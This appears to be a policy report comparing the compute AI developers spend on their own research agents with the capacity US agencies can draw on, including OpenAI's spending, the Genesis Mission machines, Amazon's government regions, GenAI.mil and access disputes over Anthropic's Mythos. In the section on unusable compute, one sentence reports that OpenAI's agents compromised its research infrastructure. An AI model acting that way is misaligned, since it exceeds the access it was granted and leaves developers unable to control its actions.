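The OpenAI estimate is one of the better ones because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses Nvidia's sales to estimate which chips OpenAI probably added each year, and then calculates how many of them that power could run. As a check, it also estimates the number of chips from the \$16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, which gives 1.64 million.

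At about \$1.50 an hour each, which is within the range of 2025 rental prices that Epoch AI uses, \$0.34 billion would rent 26,000 H100-equivalents for a year. That is 1.5% of the number OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and development (R&D) and serving customers, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final training runs. It puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, based on their stock-market filings. These estimates have wide margins of error, and they measure spending rather than computation. Experiments often leave chips idle between runs or while researchers fix errors, so their share of the computation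 may be smaller than their share of the spending.

If OpenAI's earlier proportions also held in 2026, its \$50 billion would divide roughly as follows:

| Use | Spending in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Service to customers | \$25 billion | Half of the total, as in 2025 |
| Final training runs | \$2.4 billion | 9.6% of the other half, as in 2024 |
| Agents' own inference | \$0.3–1.4 billion | 1,000 researchers at the August rate and API prices |
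| Experiments and other R&D | \$21–22 billion | The remainder |

The proportions may well have changed, but a moderate error would not close the gap between the last two rows. With 1,000 researchers, OpenAI would be spending about \$68,000 per researcher per day on R&D compute, including at most about \$4,000 on inference for agents. A government that bought its scientists the same agents could have them write the same code, but it would lack the compute to run most of the experiments.

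That would hold back a public laboratory trying to keep pace with OpenAI's research. But an agency looking for flaws in public networks or checking a company's code could do most of its work with agents alone.

### What happens to compute that a developer cannot use

In the same September report, OpenAI described what its researchers did when safety rules kept them from using some of their compute as planned. On 20 July 2026, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it required researchers to run GPT-6 Astra only in more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

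The data that followed cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. In the week after the August restriction, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

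OpenAI concludes that when new rules prevent one use of compute, the compute remains valuable and the company will find other research to use it for. The evidence comes from one type of work at one company over one week. But if the pattern holds more widely, a rule that restricts a developer's newest model will not leave spare chips for governments to rent, because the developer will want them for its next-best experiment.

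The episode also shows how quickly developers can move chips from one use to another. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so many of the same chips could probably serve customers. A developer that had to supply a government at short notice could therefore free up much of the capacity it needed within days, if it was willing to delay its own experiments.

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which suggests that the shortage is not a worldwide lack of chips either. A government might be able to rent chips from someone else, but it would need the developer's permission to run a closed frontier model on them, so permission would be part of what limits its use.

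### How fast internal use is growing

The August figures come from a period of very rapid growth. OpenAI says the median active user in its research department produced 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Tunguz reads a median of \$14 a day in late March from the company's chart, so use measured in dollars rose more than 40-fold in under five months. Much of this growth came from people who had barely used agents before, so it is unlikely to continue at that pace.

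OpenAI published new figures in November. By then, its top researchers were using up to \$23,000 of inference a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If that is the 90th percentile, use at that level had roughly tripled since August. If it is the highest figure for any single researcher, growth was slower, and the lognormal estimate for August is too high, because it puts one researcher in a hundred above \$52,000 a day.

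The agents were also becoming less dependent on people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. Where agents succeed alone, each researcher can supervise more of them, so the supply of inference is more likely to be what limits the company's research.

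If agent use tripled every three months from August 2026, even the minimum estimate of \$0.34 billion a year would pass \$5 billion by the following March. By August 2027, it would reach \$28 billion, more than half of OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026. Few governments could match that. The projection assumes that the growth rate from three months, which may be an overestimate, will hold for a year. OpenAI might also prefer to spend the money on experiments or customers. The claim that developers' agents will greatly outnumber a government's is therefore a forecast that the August figures do not establish.

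Developers' total compute is growing too, though more slowly. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, while the world's total roughly triples. It says the two companies are the most likely cause of the tight supply that raised the hourly price of AI chips by about 30% by May. A government that buys compute at market prices also pays that increase.

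### Anthropic and Google

There is more public information about Anthropic's and Google's code and total compute than about how much inference their researchers use. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said early in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Neither statement indicates how much inference was used, because an agent that produces a thousand lines of code after fifty failed attempts could use many times as many tokens as one that succeeds on the first.

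Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI, which puts its cloud spending that year at \$6.8 billion. By the second quarter of 2026, its compute spending had reportedly reached about \$6 billion a quarter. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total compute is weaker than its estimate for OpenAI because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much power Anthropic had. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, although it had spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Cheaper chips or a late burst of growth could explain the difference.

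Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is difficult to separate from the rest of the company. Google says about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes computing rented to outside customers and business customers' use of Gemini models. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's research and models used 46% of Google's AI compute, with a possible range of 32% to 67%. It estimates that DeepMind had roughly a million H100-equivalents for R&D, about the same as OpenAI. How much of that ran research agents is unknown.

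### Tracking internal inference

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a metric that would fill this gap. Each developer would record how much compute it used for each stage of training, for testing models, for experiments, for internal inference and for outside customers. An increase in internal inference relative to customers' use would suggest that AI was doing more of the company's research. The comparison can be written as a ratio:

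$$R = \frac{\text{compute for internal inference}}{\text{compute for serving customers}}$$

Suppose a developer uses 2 units of compute for its own agents and 100 for customers, so $R$ is 2%. If both amounts triple, $R$ stays at 2%, and the increase reflects the company's growth. If internal use rises to 30 units while customer use rises to 300, $R$ becomes 10%, which suggests a shift towards automated research. $R$ could also rise because customers left, so Chan and colleagues warn that market conditions affect the comparison.

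A government that wanted to check the developer's work would need to know the amounts of inference as well as their ratio, $R$. If both uses triple, $R$ stays the same, but the government has three times as much automated research to check.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring this compute use by counting arithmetic operations. But memory usually limits the speed of inference, so an hour of inference on a chip can involve far less arithmetic than an hour of training. Counting operations would then understate internal agents' share of the company's chip use. Chip-hours, adjusted for the type of chip, would better measure the capacity that agents take from other uses.

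Developers would also have to agree on what counts as internal inference. If one company counted the tokens a model generates during reinforcement learning as training and another counted them as inference, their ratios would not be comparable.

None of this requires much new record-keeping. Chan and colleagues expect that developers already track their compute closely, because they have to plan large training runs months ahead, and suggest using software to label each job by purpose. OpenAI's September report shows this is feasible, since the company had already sorted its agents' tokens by type of research and its chips by class of model.

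A second metric in the same paper, the share of R&D spending that goes to compute, is easier to calculate. OpenAI's 2025 figures of about \$8 billion for R&D compute and \$19 billion for all R&D give 42%. The share should rise as agents replace researchers' labour. But it would also rise if the company trained a larger model, so it cannot replace a direct count of internal inference.

Developers have a strong reason to keep that count secret because it would show competitors how much compute they have and how productively they use it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. Those totals would show whether research agents were taking a growing share of all frontier compute. A government would need an individual developer's figures to learn how much inference that developer had kept for itself, or to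 check that it had kept a promise to supply capacity.

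## How much computing governments can call on

A US agency that wants to use an AI model can run it on a machine the government has commissioned, rent chips in a data centre that a cloud company has built for government work, or buy access to a model from its developer. In late 2026, most of the new machines and data centres were still at the planning stage, but the Defense Department was already buying access to closed frontier models for well over a million people.

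| Source of computing | Size | Status in late 2026 | What agencies can run on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | Over 4,000 GPUs | Running | Simulations and any model whose weights they hold |
| Equinox (Argonne) | About 10,000 GPUs | In development, due in 2026 | Simulations and any model whose weights they hold |
| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 GPUs | In development, no opening date | Simulations and any model whose weights they hold |
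| Amazon's new government capacity | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts | Announced, with building due to start in 2026 | Models that Amazon offers, some of them closed |
| GenAI.mil (Defense Department) | At least 1.7 million users | Running | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |

### Machines that the government commissions

The largest of these projects belong to the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to scientific research. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) set out plans for two systems at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and arrive in 2026. Solstice would have 100,000, with no delivery date. In the meantime, the cloud company Oracle would let the department's scientists use chips it already had.

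The department said in October 2025 that construction of Equinox would begin immediately, but its progress since then is unclear. In May 2026, gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, an AI-written summary of an Nvidia blog post, reported that Equinox was being set up. A month later, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". In July, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* said they were in the early stages of development. On 20 November, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that a different machine was the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so Equinox was probably not running by then.

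That machine, Lux, is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, it has more than 4,000 MI355X GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, and ranked 14th on the November 2026 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so two could hold the 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 described earlier, which would need at least five H100s. Lux is still small by developers' standards, and the Genesis Mission gets only half its time, or 1.75 million node-hours a year. Each node is a server with eight GPUs, so this is equivalent to about 1,600 GPUs running continuously.

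Horizon, another public system, opened to its first users in Texas on 17 November (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). The National Science Foundation funded it for university researchers. In July, the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) described plans for two more machines, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

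### Which chip Solstice will use

The October 2025 announcement listed Blackwell GPUs for Solstice, but the May 2026 summary listed 100,000 GPUs from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. The published performance figures help settle which is right. They are in petaflops (a million billion operations per second) and exaflops (a thousand petaflops).

Solstice will very likely use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, although Argonne doesn't name a chip in its own descriptions of the system. In 2025, Nvidia expected Equinox and Solstice to deliver 2,200 exaflops together, or 20 petaflops for each of their 110,000 chips. The 2026 figure for Solstice alone is 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaflops per chip. That is far too high for Blackwell but matches Rubin, since TechSpot reports that a pair of Rubin GPUs delivers up to 100 petaflops.

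The change would make Solstice much more powerful with the same number of chips. It may also explain why the machine has no opening date, since the laboratory would have to wait for the newer chips.

### What the machines can run

A public laboratory can run any model whose weights it has, including models it trained itself and open-weight models, which anyone can download. To run a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude, it needs the developer's permission, whether it uses its own chips or rented ones.

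Argonne already runs an inference service that works this way. Researchers send requests over a network, much as they would to a commercial provider, and Argonne's own computers process them using language models and scientific models. They can use the service to analyse large datasets or interpret simulation results. Argonne lists no closed frontier models among those on offer, and the service's usefulness depends on how well the available models perform these tasks.

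Equinox, a mid-sized public machine, could carry about twice the traffic of DeepSeek's entire service if its operators devoted it to inference and ran it as efficiently as SemiAnalysis ran the B300s in its tests. Each B300 processed 1,779 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1, including prompt tokens, so Equinox's 10,000 Blackwell GPUs would process about 18 million per second if they performed as well. DeepSeek handled about 9 million tokens per second for all its customers on the day in 2025 for which it published figures.

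Governments probably won't devote their computing to inference. The Department of Energy wants scientists to use Equinox and Solstice to train new models for open science as well as to run them, and training could occupy many of the chips for weeks at a time. An agency that needed agents for cyber defence would also have to use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which did much worse than the best closed models on AISI's simulated network attack.

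### Amazon's regions for government

Cloud companies can offer closed models because they have agreements with developers. Amazon plans to invest up to \$50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. The new data centres would extend three sets of regions (groups of data centres that Amazon operates together):

- **GovCloud** handles unclassified but sensitive work. It opened in 2011.
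- **Secret** handles information classified at that level. It opened in 2017.
- **Top Secret** opened in 2014 and is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to outside networks.

All three were in service before the expansion. The announcement said construction would start in 2026, but not when it would finish or how the 1.3 gigawatts would be divided between the security levels. The 1.3 gigawatts will remain planned capacity until the buildings are finished.

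Agencies would be able to use Anthropic's Claude, Amazon's Nova models and open-weight models, on either Nvidia's chips or Amazon's Trainium chips. This makes the expansion more useful for frontier inference than Equinox or Solstice, even though Amazon, not the government, would own it. But not every agency may use every model in Amazon's catalogue. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported in May that the Defense Department had barred Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The department, the largest federal buyer of AI, therefore could not use Amazon's Claude capacity at that time.

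### The Pentagon's GenAI.mil

The Defense Department's main route to frontier models is GenAI.mil, a portal that it opened to military staff, civilians and contractors in December 2025. The portal first offered Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that it added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that 3 million people could use the models.

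Use has grown quickly. James Mazol, a senior research official in the department, said about 80,000 people there were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. GenAI.mil alone had reached 1.3 million users by May 2026. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes Mazol saying in September that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher figure a day later. Either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials counted users differently.

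By April, staff had also created 100,000 agents on the portal. That number is a poor measure of how much inference the agents use, because an agent that nobody runs uses none.

The portal runs on a network for controlled but unclassified information. In May, the department signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to bring their AI to its classified networks. In September, Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as future work.

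Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the most direct official support for the view that capacity limits the government. Speaking at the same conference as Mazol, he said of computing, "We don't have the capacity", and added that the whole industry had the same problem. His remedy was to reduce the cost of inference by matching each job to a model of the right size. He was talking partly about future problems, and it is unclear from his remarks whether suppliers had no more tokens to sell or the department lacked the money to buy them.

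### Government and developer totals

Comparing these systems with the developers' totals requires a common unit. An H100 does about 2 petaflops of arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, so the conversion for any other chip is:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{8-bit petaflops per chip}}{2}$$

Lux's chips do 5 petaflops each, so 4,000 of them make 10,000 H100-equivalents. A Blackwell GPU also does about 5. Nvidia gives 20 because it measures arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which is twice as fast, and assumes the chip can skip zeros, which doubles the speed again. For Rubin, TechSpot lists a full rack at 3.6 exaflops at 4 bits and 1.2 at 8 bits, a factor of three. Dividing the chip's 4-bit speed of 50 petaflops by three gives about 17 at 8 bits, or 8.3 H100-equivalents.

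Amazon has published the power of its planned data centres but not the number of chips, so its conversion has to start from power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated 1,743,000 H100-equivalents running on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 917,000 per gigawatt. At that rate:

$$1.3 \text{ gigawatts} \times 917{,}000 \approx 1{,}190{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

| System | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 |
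|---|---|---|
| Lux | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Equinox | 25,000 | 1.4% |
| Solstice with Blackwell | 250,000 | 14% |
| Solstice with Vera Rubin | 830,000 | 48% |
| Amazon's new government capacity | 1,190,000 | 68% |

The table leaves out older public machines, such as Argonne's Aurora and Oak Ridge's Frontier, which run both simulations and AI. It also leaves out the chips already in Amazon's government regions and any that other cloud companies have set aside for agencies. Of the five systems in the table, only Lux is known to have been running in November 2026, and it has less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI had a year earlier.

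The plans look large partly because the comparison is between future government capacity and a developer's past capacity. Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts is about two-thirds of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Forecasts put OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Amazon's 1.3 would then be only about a quarter of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI's capacity will probably have grown further by the time Amazon finishes building.

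Measuring by H100-equivalents gives a lower share. If OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, it will reach about 7 million H100-equivalents, and Amazon's 1.19 million would be 17% of that. But this calculation assumes that only OpenAI gets newer chips, which do more work per watt, and that Amazon keeps its 2025 mix. Amazon would presumably install newer chips as well, so the comparison by power, which gives about a quarter, is fairer.

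### Why the ratio misleads

Many users will share Amazon's total. The company says it serves more than 11,000 government agencies, and it expects them to use the new capacity for simulation and modelling, satellite image analysis and drug discovery as well as for language models. Security rules divide the capacity further, because an agency working on an unclassified network cannot use idle chips in an air-gapped region.

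Suppose Amazon splits the 1.19 million H100-equivalents evenly between the three security levels, and agencies use half of each share for inference. The Secret regions would then have about 200,000 H100-equivalents for inference. If ten agencies divided that equally, each would have 20,000, or 1.1% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. These splits are hypothetical, but any plausible split would leave a single agency with a small fraction of the 1.19 million.

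OpenAI's total also overstates what its own researchers can use. Half of it served customers, which leaves some 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development, mostly for experiments. The minimum estimate for its research agents' inference in August 2026 was equivalent to renting only 26,000. Each of the ten agencies would have nearly that much, as would Equinox.

The right comparison therefore depends on what the agency is trying to do. An agency that wanted to repeat OpenAI's experiments would have about a fortieth of the computing it needed. One that wanted to check code with as many agents as OpenAI's researchers were running in August would have roughly enough, provided that it could run a comparable model and OpenAI's use did not keep growing. Equinox would give the agency the chips but not OpenAI's model.

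The government's computing capacity and Anthropic's capacity for serving customers can also overlap. When an agency uses Claude in one of Amazon's cloud regions, the same chips could count toward both totals. Dividing one total by the other would then count those chips twice.

### What federal spending could buy

An agency can use the chips a cloud company builds for government only if it can pay for them. At \$1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, the rate used earlier for OpenAI, renting all of Amazon's planned capacity would cost about \$15.6 billion a year.

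Federal spending on AI is well below that. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, found that agencies had obligated (legally committed) \$7.2 billion under the AI contracts it counted in 2026. Agencies could spend up to \$91.8 billion under those contracts. Brookings reports that obligations had risen by 966% since 2024, from \$355 million. That starting figure looks like a mistake, because an earlier Brookings study put obligations at \$675 million, and only that figure fits the percentage.

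Other counts differ widely. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from the market research service GovWin, found \$5.6 billion in AI obligations over those three years, with growth of only 6%. The totals depend heavily on which contracts count as AI, so the tenfold rise is less certain than the size of the newest contracts.

Little is known about how much of the money pays for inference. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* attributes 98% of the spending to two industry categories, "information" and "professional and technical services". These could include both a consultant's fee for planning an AI project and a bill for tokens.

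The Defense Department holds 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9% of their potential value. That leaves about \$1 billion for all other agencies combined, an average of around \$2.5 million per contract. If a civilian agency spent the whole of an average contract on computing, it could pay for about 190 H100-equivalents for a year.

How much AI use a fixed budget buys each GenAI.mil user depends heavily on the kind of use. Giving 1.7 million people \$30 a month each would cost \$612 million a year, about 8.5% of the \$7.2 billion. The figures for ordinary questions are based on a price of \$10 per million tokens and a total of 2,000 tokens for each question and its answer. The agent prices below come from use of OpenAI's models in the second half of 2026.

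| Use | Price | What \$30 a month buys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | \$0.02 each (assumed) | 1,500 questions |
| An agent like GPT-6.2 Astra in the Zero Energy test | \$11 an hour | 2.7 hours |
| An agent like those of OpenAI's researchers | At least \$38 an hour | At most 47 minutes |

The Pentagon could therefore afford to let nearly everyone ask questions all month, but could give each of them only a few hours a month with an agent. If it spent the same \$612 million only on the half-million people who use the portal almost daily, each would have \$102 a month, enough for about nine hours of an agent at the Zero Energy price. A bulk discount would buy more hours.

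Matching the amount of inference OpenAI's own staff use would cost far more. OpenAI's median researcher was using \$600 of inference a day in August. At that rate, half a million people would use \$300 million a day and exhaust the whole \$7.2 billion in 24 days, and few of them do work that would justify that spending. A team of 1,000 cyber defenders would use \$600,000 a day, or about \$219 million a year, which the Defense Department could afford if a developer would sell it the tokens.

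## The case that other limits come first

Even with a developer willing to sell tokens and a budget to pay for them, an agency may be unable to run a frontier model. It also needs permission to use the model, security approval for the network where the model will run, and staff who can direct the agents. People who doubt that capacity is the main problem argue that one of these limits usually stops a government long before it runs out of tokens. A formula that extends the earlier example of water-utility agents captures the argument:

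$$\text{agents running} = P \times A \times \min(N_{\text{budget}},\ N_{\text{staff}},\ N_{\text{tokens}})$$

$P$ is 1 if the agency has permission to use the model and 0 if it doesn't, and $A$ works the same way for security approval. Each $N$ is the number of agents that the agency's money, people or tokens would support.

The doubters think $P$ and $A$ are often zero. A government that rents a model can lose access to it through a contract dispute or an order from another part of the same government. Developers release new models every few months, and each one has to reach government networks before officials can use it. Agencies that have permission and approval set their budgets when suppliers were charging almost nothing for AI, and few of their staff know how to run agents in large numbers. Extra tokens help only an agency that has solved all of these problems. The events of 2026 support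 much of this argument, although the classified networks are an important exception.

### The April dispute over Mythos

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and in early April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access through its Glasswing programme. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, was using the model by 19 April. Later that month, Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, and the White House objected.

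The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons for the objection. Officials feared misuse of the model, which a small group from a private online forum had already accessed without authorisation. They also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's use. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to help.

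In the worst case, Anthropic had a fixed amount of capacity for Mythos, all of it in use, and divided it equally. Going from 50 to 120 users would then cut each user's share by 58%. But Anthropic could have avoided this by serving the government first or by moving chips from other products.

An Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, and added that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations. Anthropic had a commercial reason to say so, and it was short of chips overall. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves \$9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Anthropic's chatbot had suffered outages and that the company sometimes rationed use at peak hours. But a company can be short of chips for a chatbot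 with millions of users and still have enough to serve one specialised model to 120 organisations.

Anthropic went ahead with a larger version of the plan. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. The company said it had worked with the US government and others for several weeks beforehand. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. If a fixed supply had been divided equally, the government's share would have fallen by 75%, yet later reports on the NSA's use of Mythos describe trouble with permission and do not mention slow service.

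In April, the limit on the 70 companies was permission, since Anthropic was ready to supply them. The government feared a future shortage of capacity. The public record doesn't explain why the White House changed its position. Anthropic may have added chips or promised the NSA priority, or officials may have become less worried about security. The NSA's token use and waiting times are not public either, so its service may have slowed without outsiders noticing.

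### How the NSA lost Mythos 5

The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in the year, after they failed to agree on the use of Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The NSA is part of the department, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the agency to keep using an Anthropic model. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, told Axios that such exceptions appear when other agencies do not want to be bound by one agency's failed negotiation.

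In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version of the model. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the loss to the supply-chain label, but the direct cause was a separate administration order that put export controls on Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5. Anthropic says that the order took effect immediately and required it to keep out foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Because the company could not check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone, including American intelligence analysts.

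Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts received notice on Friday 19 June. One source told the outlet that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. According to another account, made public by a journalist at The Economist, the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

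The interruption was short. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. These reportedly numbered more than 100 and included government agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The government lifted the export controls altogether on 30 June.

Permission was clearly the binding constraint here. Losing access did not change the affected analysts' skills or budget, and more chips would not have restored the model. It is unclear from the reports how much work stopped, on what day the NSA regained access, or whether its analysts had been short of tokens before the order. If they had been, capacity would have become the limit again as soon as access returned.

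On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could have several meanings, each with different implications for capacity. If the NSA uses a service that an AI company controls, the company's rate limits apply. If it runs a copy of the model in a government data centre, it depends on the chips installed there. It might also want a model only to test the security of classified networks, which could take a limited number of runs.

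Kosiba did not say which models the agency already had or whether any company had given it an unreleased one. Two government documents from June help explain the ambition. An executive order created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A national security directive told agencies to make the most advanced models available without delay and to use several suppliers to avoid depending on one. As Defense One describes them, neither document sets an amount of inference.

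Kosiba's remark suggests that the NSA's leaders were thinking mainly about permission, and a second supplier would have protected the agency in June. But officials who ask for every model may not yet have run short of tokens. The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley complained about lacking capacity only a few weeks later.

### How long new models take to reach agencies

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached federal agencies between three and four weeks after its public release, which the government had already slowed. When OpenAI previewed the model on 26 June, customers needed government clearance to use it (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) puts the number of vetted partners at about 20. The Commerce Department then cleared a wider release, which followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

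Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported on 4 August that agencies could use GPT-5.6. Defense One says the model became available to them in August, so they waited 23 to 26 days after its public release. Agencies use it through a version of ChatGPT authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. OpenAI was already offering them GPT-5.5 under that authorisation. The wait was therefore the time needed to add a model to an approved product, and a company without one would probably take longer.

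AISI's estimate that time horizons on hacking tasks double every 4.7 months gives a rough idea of what such a delay costs. If an agency is always $t$ months behind and the doubling time is $D$ months, then:

$$\text{share of time horizon lost} = 1 - 2^{-t/D}$$

A 26-day delay shortens the horizon by about 12%. In AISI's tests, a twentyfold increase in tokens per task made the horizon seven times as long, so the delay had about the same effect as losing 18% of the tokens for each task. That loss is small compared with the gap between a government's capacity and a developer's. But progress is less smooth than the formula assumes. An agency using GPT-5.6 Sol while it waited for GPT-6 Astra might have been unable to do a job like the Zero Energy attack at all.

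ChatGPT took far longer to reach the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February, and the portal added ChatGPT 203 days later, on 31 August. In mid-June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) still gave a date almost two months too early. By the formula, a 203-day lag removes 63% of the horizon. The actual loss was smaller because the portal's users had Google's Gemini throughout.

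Approving commercial models for the most highly classified networks raises harder questions. The Decoder reports that a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, will assess how to run the models safely on those networks.

Approval was probably the binding constraint for GPT-5.6, but the dates alone don't prove it. OpenAI may have spent part of those weeks installing enough chips in its government service, in which case limited capacity caused some of the delay. Microsoft also offers GPT-5.6 through its government cloud, and if that service opened earlier, the wait was shorter for agencies that use it. The reason for the much longer delay at the Pentagon is unknown.

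### The shortage of chips for classified networks

The best evidence against the view that other limits come first is from the intelligence agencies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a chip shortage in May was keeping the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from using or even testing the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require liquid cooling and a great deal of power. The White House had approved a secret \$9 billion request for chips and supporting facilities, but Congress still had to agree to it. The White House was also moving another \$800 million to buy capacity sooner.

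Agencies could not simply rent these chips from the ordinary market, because companies can't quickly convert a commercial data centre for classified work. Staff could have moved some work to unclassified networks, but that would have risked exposing secrets.

The NSA needed a new contract as well as new chips, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency. Either one alone would have achieved nothing. In such a case no single limit is binding, because the government has to loosen two at once. The article mentions no contract problem for the CIA, so chips may have been the only obstacle there.

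The shortage arose partly because the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years to build suitable facilities. More money then would have prevented it, but by May 2026 more money could only start a long construction project, so capacity was the limit in the short run.

The shortage also affected permission. Mythos can run on the previous generation of chips, and officials said Wiles let the NSA keep using Anthropic's model to work around the shortage. The formula doesn't capture this link because it treats the limits as independent.

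The account relies on unnamed current and former officials, and people seeking \$9 billion have a reason to stress how badly they need it. It also doesn't show how much the agencies would have used the newest ChatGPT with access to it.

### The end of introductory prices

In 2025, federal agencies signed AI contracts for \$1. *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey warned in October that commercial prices would replace these deals through 2027. The change coincides with a move from chatbots to agents, which use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task.

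A new agreement with OpenAI makes the change less abrupt. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, from 10 September, waives the usual licence fee of \$15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, says agencies need make no minimum order or spending commitment and pay only for what they use, so every additional token adds to an agency's bill.

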